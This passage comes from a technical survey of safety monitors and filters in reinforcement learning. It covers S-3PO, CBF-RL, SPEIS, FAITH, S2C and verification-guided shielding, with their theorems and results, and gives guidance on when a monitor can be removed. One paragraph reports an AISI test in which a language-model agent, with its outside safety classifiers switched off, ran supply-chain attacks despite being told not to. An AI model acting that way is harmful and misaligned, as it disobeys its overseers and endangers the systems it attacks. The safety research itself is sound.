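
### An exact result and the gap that remains

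Sun and colleagues prove that, from a safe start, a run with the monitor has zero imagined cost if and only if the run without it has no violation, and that in that case the two runs are identical. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a simulator that matches the real system. After training, the policy no longer needs the simulator.

A second theorem shows that S-3PO converges to a policy with no imagined cost in expectation. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally connected this average to the result for individual runs. The connection should be easy if the average is exactly zero. The imagined cost is never negative when the monitor works as defined, so a zero average means that violations have probability zero.

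The greater difficulty is that training may never bring the average imagined cost to exactly zero. An average of 0.001 could mean that one run in 1,000 has a cost of 1. In that run, the policy without its monitor would enter a state it had never seen in training, and the theorem doesn't limit what would happen next. Like SCPO with a limit of zero, S-3PO probably relies on its fallback rule most of the time.

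### Nine tests without the monitor

Sun and colleagues trained four simulated robots to reach goals among either solid pillars or hazards that the robots could enter at a cost. The table gives each finished policy's average cost per run without a monitor. The "TRPO + monitor" column is for an agent trained with the same monitor as S-3PO but without the imagined cost.

| Task | TRPO | SCPO | TRPO + monitor | S-3PO |
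|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.262 | 0.052 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.521 | 0.070 | 0.087 | 0.171 |
| Point, 1 pillar | 0.241 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.411 | 0.006 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| Point, 8 pillars | 3.155 | 0.259 | 0.691 | 0.015 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.384 | 0.392 | 0.260 | 0.031 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.356 | 0.238 | 0.383 | 0 |
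| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.240 | 0.142 | 0.354 | 0.344 |

The swimmer results are the clearest evidence that the imagined cost works. With the monitor on, both monitored agents had almost no violations by the end of training. Without it, the cost rose to 0.260 for the agent trained only on reward and to 0.031 for S-3PO.

S-3PO did badly on the walker, a two-legged robot. Without the monitor, its cost was higher than that of plain TRPO, which had no safety training. The monitor had not worked properly before it was removed, either. At the end of training, the walker still had a cost of 0.267 per run with the monitor on, even though the paper describes S-3PO as free of training violations. The monitor's guarantee assumes that the robot can produce any acceleration within its limits and that only one obstacle is critical at a time. A walking robot probably doesn't meet the first condition.

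The zeros in the table are also uncertain. Each test lasted 10,000 steps, or about ten full-length episodes, and each figure averages two training runs, so a zero means no failures in about twenty episodes. At 95% confidence, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per episode.

The S-3PO ant triggered its monitor about once in 10,000 steps, so removing the monitor could have changed at most about a tenth of its 1,000-step runs. The point robot with one hazard still triggered the monitor 28 times per 1,000 steps but had no safety cost when it ran without it, so most of those interventions were probably unnecessary. Safety reduced reward on some tasks. S-3PO earned 16% less than TRPO on the ant and 22% less with eight pillars.

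### A filter and a barrier reward together

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, aimed for a method light enough to train a humanoid robot in thousands of parallel simulations. Solving an optimisation problem at every step of every simulation would be slow, so their filter uses a formula. It treats the robot as a point at position q whose velocity v the policy chooses, and requires

a · v ≥ b, with a = ∇h(q) and b = −αh(q)

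Here h is a control barrier function, ∇h is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α sets how quickly h may fall. If the proposed velocity meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise it executes

v_safe = v + (b − a · v) a / ‖a‖²

which is the nearest velocity that does. For the vehicle, h is the distance to the wall and a is −1, because speed towards the wall reduces the distance. With α = 2, h = 1 and a proposal of 12 m/s, b is −2 and a · v is −12. The formula gives 12 + 10 × (−1) = 2 m/s, the same as the barrier rule v ≤ 2h.

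The training reward also has a barrier term:

min(a · v − b, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖² / s²) − 1

The first part grows linearly with the breach of the barrier condition. The second measures the size of the correction and never falls below −1. The constant s sets how large the correction must be before this second part levels off. With s = 0.5, the vehicle's proposal of 12 m/s receives a penalty of −10 − 1 = −11, and 5 m/s receives −4. At 2.5 m/s the penalty is −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13, so the second part makes up a larger share of the penalty when the policy is only slightly over the limit. In the navigation task below, Yang and colleagues multiply the whole term by 100.

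The filter prevents the violation, and the barrier term gives the learning algorithm a signal that the proposed action was unsafe.

### What the barrier proof covers

The filter's condition comes from continuous time, but a simulation advances in steps of length Δt. Yang and colleagues prove that a controller which meets the condition everywhere satisfies

h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h(q₀) − μ / (αΔt)

after k steps, provided that αΔt is greater than 0 and at most 1. The error μ is the most by which a straight-line prediction of h can be wrong in one step, and it shrinks faster than Δt. For the vehicle it is zero, and the bound reduces to the familiar loss of 20% of the distance per step.

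For a round obstacle, the error is small but not zero. With α = 2 and steps of 0.005 seconds, if a robot moves at 1 m/s and stays at least 1 metre from the obstacle's centre, the last term is about 1.25 millimetres, so a small safety margin would cover it.

The theorem assumes that h is smooth and that the system stays within a bounded region. More importantly, it applies only to a controller that already meets the barrier condition. The filtered system meets this condition by construction, but the proof does not show that the policy will meet it without the filter, so the case for removing the filter rests on experiments.

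### Filter only, reward only, or both

In the main comparison, a point robot had to reach a goal in a square world without hitting obstacles or walls. Yang and colleagues trained it with the filter, the barrier reward, both or neither, and tested each policy in 1,000 random worlds.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
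| Reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Both | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse on its own than the policy trained with neither. Könighofer and colleagues found the same dependence in Snake.

Almost all of the policy's improvement when run without the filter came from the barrier reward. Adding the filter to training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 test worlds. The filter did keep the robot safe while it learned, and it made training converge faster.

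Training with the filter may also have made the policy more robust. Yang and colleagues tested the policies without a filter while adding random disturbances to the robot's motion, scaled to 20% of its top speed. The policy trained with both the filter and the reward succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the one trained with only the reward. That gap is too large to be chance variation between test worlds, although training the policies again might change it.

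According to the abstract, CBF-RL enables safe deployment without a run-time filter. But in this test, removing the filter from the policy trained with both raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

### A humanoid on obstacles and stairs

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran them on the real machine without further training or a filter. Each policy sets target positions for 12 joints in the lower body, 50 times a second. Writing a barrier function for all the joints would be difficult, so the barriers use simplified models. For obstacles, h is the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, each treated as a cylinder. To keep the robot from catching its toes on stairs, h is the horizontal distance between the swinging foot and the next riser.

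On an obstacle course, the robot changed its own speed and direction to avoid obstacles even when its velocity command would have led to a collision. It did this without the filter, but still needed a depth camera to find the obstacles. On stairs, it could not see the terrain and relied on sensing its own body. It climbed wooden stairs with 14-centimetre risers and outdoor concrete stairs with risers of similar height. Indoors, it also climbed stairs with 30-centimetre risers, where a policy trained without CBF-RL clipped a riser and stumbled.

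These trials show that the approach can work on a complex machine, but Yang and colleagues report no success rates for the hardware, so it isn't clear how often it works. The reward for stair climbing also included a penalty on foot force and a foot height that depended on the next stair, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference on the high stairs.

### A safety module that corrects nothing

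Some methods have a safety component that runs only in training and never changes an action. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) presents one such method, SPEIS, and describes it as using its "safety module only during training". Some of the same researchers worked on ITES, the subgoal method of Gorbov and colleagues.

The module consists of a critic, which predicts how much time the robot will spend within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, and a Lagrange multiplier. A second network proposes subgoals about halfway to the goal, measured in steps. Training pulls the policy's actions towards those it would take if the subgoal were its destination. When training ends, the designers discard the critic, the multiplier and the subgoal network, and keep only the policy. In ITES, by contrast, the finished agent still needs its subgoal policy.

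SPEIS has no monitor by the definitions used here, and its agent was end-to-end from the start. The agent collides during training, and each collision ends the episode with a large penalty. Discarding the module therefore removes no protection, so it is much easier than switching off a filter.

The module still clearly affected what the policy learned. In Safety Gym, the finished policy's collision rate was 2.5% for a point robot, 5.1% for a car and 5.8% for a four-legged robot, compared with 11.1%, 23.9% and 20% when the policy was trained without the module. Success rates were similar or slightly higher with the module. The subgoals also mattered. Without them, a Lagrangian agent reached the goal in only 2% of runs with the four-legged robot.

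Angulo and colleagues also tested a simulated vehicle in narrow corridors that required two turns. SPEIS succeeded in 84% of runs and collided in 2%. A classical route planner with full knowledge of the map always succeeded, but took an average of 51 seconds to plan each route.

### What is left after removal

The table compares the four methods. "None" in the last column means that no theorem covers the policy on its own.

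| Method | Knowledge needed in training | Signal from an intervention | Guarantee without the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAILR | Which states are unsafe; a backup policy that is safe from the start; estimates of each action's risk | A reward of −1 and the end of the recorded run | Failure probability close to the backup's, if the policy is close enough to optimal in the surrogate problem |
| S-3PO | An energy function and an accurate simulator | The increase in energy that the monitor prevented, with a limit of zero | No violation if the imagined cost is exactly zero |
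| CBF-RL | A barrier function, its gradient and a simplified model of motion | A penalty for breaching the barrier and for the size of the correction | None |
| SPEIS | A cost for being near obstacles | No interventions | None |

SAILR has the most useful guarantee of the four because the limit on a policy's risk rises only slightly when the policy is slightly worse than optimal. S-3PO's result does not cover a policy that almost reaches zero. SAILR's guarantee also does not require smooth or deterministic dynamics. But it needs a risk estimate that is accurate in every state, which for a complex robot may be as hard to obtain as S-3PO's simulator.

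The guarantees for SAILR and S-3PO hold only if the policy later faces the same starting states and dynamics as in training. Neither method teaches the policy to recover from the states that the monitor kept it out of, because SAILR discards everything that happens after an intervention and S-3PO's imagined cost extends only one step ahead.

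## Deciding whether to keep or remove the monitor

In Yang and colleagues' navigation test, even the best policy failed more often without its filter, so an engineer needs a good reason to remove a working monitor. A common reason is that monitors reduce performance by stopping the agent from doing things that would earn reward. In theory, though, this loss disappears if the monitor is good enough, the agent trains for long enough, and the monitor stays in place afterwards.

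### Why a perfect filter costs no reward

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, start from the largest possible safe set, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure for ever. They call an action safe if every state it could lead to lies in this set. A perfect filter φ receives the state s and the proposed action a, and executes φ(s, a), where

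φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a

φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe

For the vehicle that can stop within one step, a filter that lowers every speed above 10h to 10h is perfect. The barrier filter is not perfect because its 2h limit makes it change safe proposals too, such as 5h.

Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process, the agent may propose any action, and the next state and reward follow from the filtered action φ(s, a). Every run stays in the safe set, however bad the policy is. The filtered process is also an ordinary Markov decision process, so an algorithm that provably converges on such processes still converges if it explores enough.

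The main result concerns reward. A policy that is optimal in the filtered process, when run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never risks a failure. To prove this, Oh and colleagues compare two equations. With the filter, the highest expected total reward from state s satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

For an agent that has no filter but may choose only safe actions, it satisfies

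V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Across all proposals a, φ(s, a) produces every safe action and no others, so both maxima are over the same set of actions. Because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so V(s) is the same in both cases. A policy within ε of the best filtered value is therefore also within ε of the best safe value.

Markgraf and colleagues earlier proved that the optimum is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Their result compares two filtered agents, whereas Oh and colleagues compare a filtered agent with the best safe agent of any kind. They can make this comparison only because their filter permits every safe action.

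### What the theorem leaves out

If the filter is too strict, the policy is optimal only among those the filter permits. Suppose the vehicle starts 1 metre from the wall and its reward is its speed. With the perfect filter, it can drive at 10 m/s for one step, which earns 10, and then stop. With the barrier filter, its best speeds are 2, 1.6, 1.28 m/s and so on. The discounted total reward is then 9.6 if γ is 0.99, a loss of about 4%, but only 7.1 if γ is 0.9, because a lower γ gives less weight to later rewards.

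If the filter is too loose, it allows actions that lead the agent out of the safe set, and the safety result no longer holds. Oh and colleagues recommend the most permissive filter available, which helps the agent earn reward but leaves the least room for errors in the model.

The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly the agent learns, a question Oh and colleagues leave open. Even if a good policy exists, the algorithm may not find it. For example, in the pendulum experiment of Markgraf and colleagues, A2C did very badly behind a filter until they added a penalty for corrections.

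Finally, like the result of Markgraf and colleagues, the theorem applies only while the filter is on. It holds both for a filter that lowers unsafe speeds to 10h and for one that stops the vehicle at every unsafe proposal, since both count as perfect. But the policy loses reward for proposing 12h only with the second filter, so the theorem does not show what the policy has learned.

### Two driving tasks with a learned filter

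Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated three-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The car's observations have 72 dimensions in the first task and 40 in the second, but the classical computation of the largest safe set becomes impractical above about six dimensions. So they trained a backup policy and an estimate of how safe each state is, and built two filters from them.

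The value-based filter uses only the estimate. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the backup policy, and permits the action only if the car reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still. This filter resembles Goodall and Belardinelli's monitor but uses a simulator instead of a Gaussian process.

With the rollout filter, the car had no violations in any of five training runs on either task. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO or soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. On the goal task, the filtered agents got as much reward as the unfiltered soft actor-critic agent. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter learned faster and finished with more reward than any other. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the wall causes many failures early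 in training, and that the filter keeps the agent from wasting time on them.

These results support the claim that filtering need not reduce reward, at least on two simple tasks with fixed obstacles. The lack of violations is less surprising, because the filter could simulate the outcome of each action in advance. A filter on a real car would have to rely on an imperfect model. Oh and colleagues kept the filter on throughout, so the experiments don't show how the policies would drive without it.

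### Training and playing with the same filter

A permanent filter works better if the policy has trained with it. *Turning Safety into Competence* tests this with a game between two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and it loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In an attack-and-defence version, one robot tries to reach a line while the other tries to stop it.

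The method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated adversary that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policy with the filter on, and keeps the same filter for the real game. The comparison includes four ordinary safe learning methods, each tested without the filter and with it added after training. The table gives percentages of games and how much adding the filter changed them.

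| Training | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C, filter throughout | 77.5 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Episode ends at a violation | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 |
| Penalty for violations | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 |
| CPO | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 |
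| Lagrangian | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 |

Adding the filter after training made most of the policies safer but hardly better at the symmetric game. In attack and defence, it reduced the win rate of three of the four policies, by as much as 22 percentage points. The policies kept proposing moves that the filter rejected. Brorholt and colleagues found the same problem when they added shields to trained agents.

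S2C has a theorem similar to the one by Oh and colleagues. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, then neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. The filter in the experiments was imperfect, since S2C still broke a safety rule in about one game in ten.

The researchers also ran the robot against a human, whose tactics it had not encountered in training. S2C reached the line in seven of ten attacks and stopped the human in seven of ten defences, with safe rates of 80% and 90%. The other methods did worse at the task. CPO stayed safe in every defence, but only because it wandered across the field and let the human through each time. Ten trials are too few to estimate these rates precisely, since eight safe games in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The comparison methods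 also apparently played the human without a filter, so these trials can't show how much of S2C's advantage came from training with a filter rather than from using one during the games.

### A learned filter for a humanoid

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a humanoid with 29 joints that must keep its whole body out of a protected region, such as the space around a person. A safety critic learns to predict the worst intrusion that will follow an action if the robot then does its best to avoid one. A second network, the filter, learns the smallest change that makes the proposed action safe according to the critic. The task policy trains on the ordinary reward with the filter applied to its actions.

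When no safe action exists, a barrier filter's quadratic program has no solution, but this filter still moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. After a hard push, the simulated humanoid gave up its balance and fell away from the protected region.

Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with an unfiltered walking policy and with barrier filters of different strictness, over 4,096 simulated runs.

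| Method | Walking: safe runs | Walking: return | After a push: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% |
| Barrier filter, strictest | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.5% |
| Barrier filter, slightly looser | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.4% |
| Barrier filter, looser still | 99.7% | 2,362 | 78.6% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% |

When walking, FAITH was as safe as the two strictest barrier filters and earned at least 8% more reward. After a push, its lead over the strictest barrier filter was about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The barrier filters corrected a policy that had never trained with them, so part of FAITH's advantage in walking may come from its training rather than from a better filter. An experiment on a simulated car supports this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues stopped training the car's policy through the filter, its return fell from 19.2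 to 9.0 and its safety rate fell slightly.

FAITH has no formal guarantee. The result of Oh and colleagues would apply to a perfect version of its filter, but the real filter depends on a learned critic that can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the controller on a physical humanoid but did not measure how often it succeeded. An engineer who keeps such a filter is assuming that it prevents more failures than it causes, and has to test that assumption.

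### Reasons to remove it, and the case for improving it instead

The most common practical complaint about monitors is that they are slow. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) compared the time needed to compute an episode with a shield checking every action and with the policy alone. Episodes with the shield took 31 to 40 times as long in a simple two-dimensional navigation task and between four and five times as long in a robot navigation task.

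Such ratios can exaggerate the problem. If a policy needs 0.1 milliseconds per decision and the shield makes this 40 times longer, the total is 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a robot that acts every 20 milliseconds. Some monitors are also faster. FAITH's filter was 18 times faster than a version that searched numerically through 1,025 possible actions, and S2C ran its policy and filter together 50 times a second on a small computer on the robot. These fast filters are neural networks without guarantees, so an engineer who replaces a slow, proven shield with one of them loses the proof, but probably gives up less safety than by having no monitor.

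Missing sensors are harder to work around. Yang and colleagues' humanoid climbed stairs without seeing them, but the barrier function used in its training needed the distance from its foot to the next riser. The simulator supplied that distance, which the real robot could not measure. A policy can sometimes manage without it, for example by lifting the robot's feet higher on every step, but a monitor cannot run its check without the distance.

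Designers can respond by building another monitor from the sensors that remain. FAITH's filter uses 64 laser distance readings around the robot, so it does not need a map of the protected region. But a monitor with poorer information has to keep a larger margin to be equally safe. If the laser readings are off by up to 20 centimetres, a filter that relies on them needs to keep the robot 20 centimetres further away. In a narrow corridor this could leave the robot unable to move, and then a well-tested policy might be the better option.

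Excessive caution is a weaker reason to remove a monitor. Carr and colleagues found that a rover short of time did better once its strict shield was gone. But by the theorem of Oh and colleagues, a correct filter lowers long-run performance only if it is too cautious, so a looser monitor is the first thing to try. On the humanoid, for example, loosening the strictest barrier filter twice raised the walking return by 13% and reduced the share of safe runs by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Removal makes more sense if the caution comes from uncertainty that nobody can reduce and occasional violations are acceptable.

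Carr and colleagues point out that a single network is also easier to analyse if the aim is to study how the policy behaves. Safety, however, is usually easier to prove with a monitor. If the monitor is correct, the proof covers every policy, so the engineer can retrain the policy without proving anything again. Without the monitor, the proof has to deal with the network itself, which is much harder.

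### Why few interventions can be misleading

Suppose a car's policy drifts 1 centimetre to the right at every step, and a filter moves the car back to the middle of the lane whenever it is 1 metre off. The filter intervenes on only 1% of steps. But if the edge of the road is 3 metres from the middle of the lane, then without the filter the car leaves the road after 300 steps on every run.

The intervention rate is low because each correction returns the car to a position where the policy drives well for another 99 steps. The rate covers only the states that the monitor kept the car in, so it doesn't measure how the policy drives 2 metres from the middle of the lane. The policy may never have been there in training either.

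Counting runs instead of steps avoids much of this problem, because removing the monitor can add no more risk than the share of runs in which it intervened at least once. In the example, that share is 100% for runs of 300 steps, so the limit correctly gives no reassurance. The limit holds only if the policy no longer changes and the runs start from the same situations as runs in actual use.

An engineer can also turn off the monitor's corrections in simulation while it still records what it would have changed. This shows whether the policy recovers without the correction or moves further into danger. Some runs should start close to danger, in states the monitor would normally prevent, to test recovery directly.

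### How many clean runs are enough

If a policy fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
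|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

For ten runs, the exact formula gives 26% and the approximation gives 30%. Even after a thousand runs without a failure, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each make ten runs a day could still have 30 failures a day. A single failure in the thousand runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.47%.

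The runs have to be independent. A thousand repetitions from the same starting state in a simulator without randomness count as one test. The tested policy must also be the one the engineer intends to use, because further training can change it and make the old record irrelevant. If the engineer picks the policy with the best test record out of 50, that policy needs a fresh set of runs, because its record may have been due to luck.

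In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a test of a language-model agent. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI switched off the outside classifiers that normally block the agent's attacks. The test therefore measured the model alone and is not an example of gradually removing a monitor.

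### Changing the conditions

The 3/n limit applies only to the mix of situations in the test. For example, testing the humanoid only on ordinary walking would have missed how much worse its unfiltered policy did after a push. The policy kept clear of the protected region in 80% of ordinary walking runs but in only 22% of runs that began with a push, even though its training had included recovering from pushes.

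Before removing a monitor, an engineer should therefore vary the conditions that are likely to change in use, such as friction, load, wind, sensor noise and delays. People and other robots need particular attention because they react to the agent. In the touchdown game, a policy's safe rate depends on its opponent, which may look for situations that the policy handles badly.

Running the same tests with the monitor on helps show whether removing it caused the failures. If a heavier load causes failures both with and without the monitor, the monitor's model is probably wrong too, and keeping it would not have helped much. If the failures appear only without it, the policy still depends on the monitor under that load.

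### Proving that the policy is safe

A neural network verifier can find dangerous inputs that testing misses. It takes a condition on the input and a description of a bad output, then searches for an input that meets the condition and produces a bad output. For the vehicle, the condition could be a distance between 1 and 10 metres, and a bad output could be any speed above 10h. The verifier returns either a distance in that range at which the policy drives too fast or a proof that there is none.

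Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each of their two tasks, then examined the five best at two-dimensional navigation. None had collided in 100 random trials, but the verifier found unsafe inputs for all five.

When the same policies were later tested without a shield, their collision rates were between 0.21% and 0.62%. If these are rates per run, each policy had a 54% to 81% chance of completing 100 trials without a collision, so a clean record was not surprising. Corsi and colleagues also report that none of the hundreds of trained policies they analysed was safe for every input.

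An unsafe input does not prove that the policy will fail in practice, since the agent might never reach that state. A successful proof is more informative, but the engineer has to choose the right property. Proving that no action causes an immediate collision is not enough for a vehicle that brakes gradually, because it may already be going too fast to stop. The verifier has to show that, from any state in the safe set, every action the policy takes keeps the agent in the set. A policy with this property needs no monitor, as long as the agent starts in the set and the model is right.

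Such a proof would be the best evidence for removing the monitor, but it is difficult to get. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size. The tool that Corsi and colleagues used supports only some types of network. The proof also relies on a model of the environment, as a shield does, so if the model leaves out wind, neither the proof nor the shield will account for it.

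### Keeping the shield only where the proof fails

A policy that fails verification in a few places may be provably safe everywhere else. Corsi and colleagues use this to switch the shield off in part of the state space:

1. A fast sampling method divides the possible inputs into regions that look safe and regions that do not.
2. The verifier checks the regions that look safe. If it finds a bad input in one, that region counts as unsafe.
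3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe regions into a smaller number of larger ones. There were about 60,000 before merging in the two-dimensional task, too many to search through at every step.
4. In use, the program looks up the current input. In an unsafe region the shield checks the action, and elsewhere the policy acts alone.

Merging can place some safe inputs in an unsafe region. The shield then runs on those inputs unnecessarily, which takes extra time but does not weaken the guarantee.

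Suppose the verifier proves the vehicle's policy safe at every distance above 1 metre from the wall and finds a speed of 12h at 0.4 metres. The shield then runs only within 1 metre of the wall. If the vehicle spends most of its time further away, it rarely has to wait for the shield.

The table shows what Corsi and colleagues measured for five policies on each task. Computing time is relative to the policy without any shield.

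| Task | Time with a full shield | Share of steps with the partial shield on | Time with the partial shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional navigation | 31–40× | 29–45% | 13–22× |
| Robot navigation | 4.4–4.8× | 1–62% | 1.5–3.6× |

The full shield had changed only 5% to 11% of actions in the two-dimensional task, so even the partial shield was on far more often than it was needed. Looking up the region also takes time. One robot policy used its shield on only 1.3% of steps but still took 1.6 times as long as it would have without one.

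Verification took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster. That is acceptable for a finished policy, but the engineer has to repeat it whenever the policy changes. For the robot task, Corsi and colleagues used only the sampling method, so the low figures there are guaranteed probabilistically rather than proven.

Partial removal helps with little besides computing limits, because the machine still has to carry the shield, its model and every sensor it needs. But partial removal is the only form of removal discussed here that can preserve the original shield's full guarantee. Corsi and colleagues plan to use the method during training, where they could turn off the shield in each region as soon as the policy was provably safe there. This would avoid the crashes that gradual removal causes when it is random or follows a timetable.

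### Matching the design to the situation

An engineer who keeps the monitor can still train the policy to rely on it less, for example with Yang and colleagues' barrier reward. The policy is then less likely to fail if a sensor fault disables the monitor.

| Situation | Design | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A single violation is unacceptable, and an accurate monitor runs fast enough on the machine | Train with the monitor and keep the same one in use | The model remains accurate, and an alarm reports when it does not |
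| The monitor is accurate but too slow to check every step | Keep the shield only where verification fails, as Corsi and colleagues do | The network is small enough to verify |
| The machine is too complex for an exact monitor | Keep a learned filter such as FAITH's, and train the policy through it | Tests show an acceptable failure rate, because no proof exists |
| The monitor needs measurements that only a laboratory or simulator provides | Train with the monitor and discourage interventions, as in SAILR or CBF-RL, then remove it | The policy passes its tests alone, with the sensors it will have in use |
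| Violations are unfortunate but affordable, and the monitor is much stricter than the task | Loosen the monitor, or remove it gradually if that is impossible | The failures during removal are affordable too |
| Failures in training are harmless, and nobody has a suitable monitor | Train a single policy with a constraint, such as a Lagrangian method | The number of clean runs matches the failure rate that the application can tolerate |
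| A policy trained without a monitor turns out to be unsafe | Add a monitor and continue training with it on | The policy learns to work within the monitor's limits |
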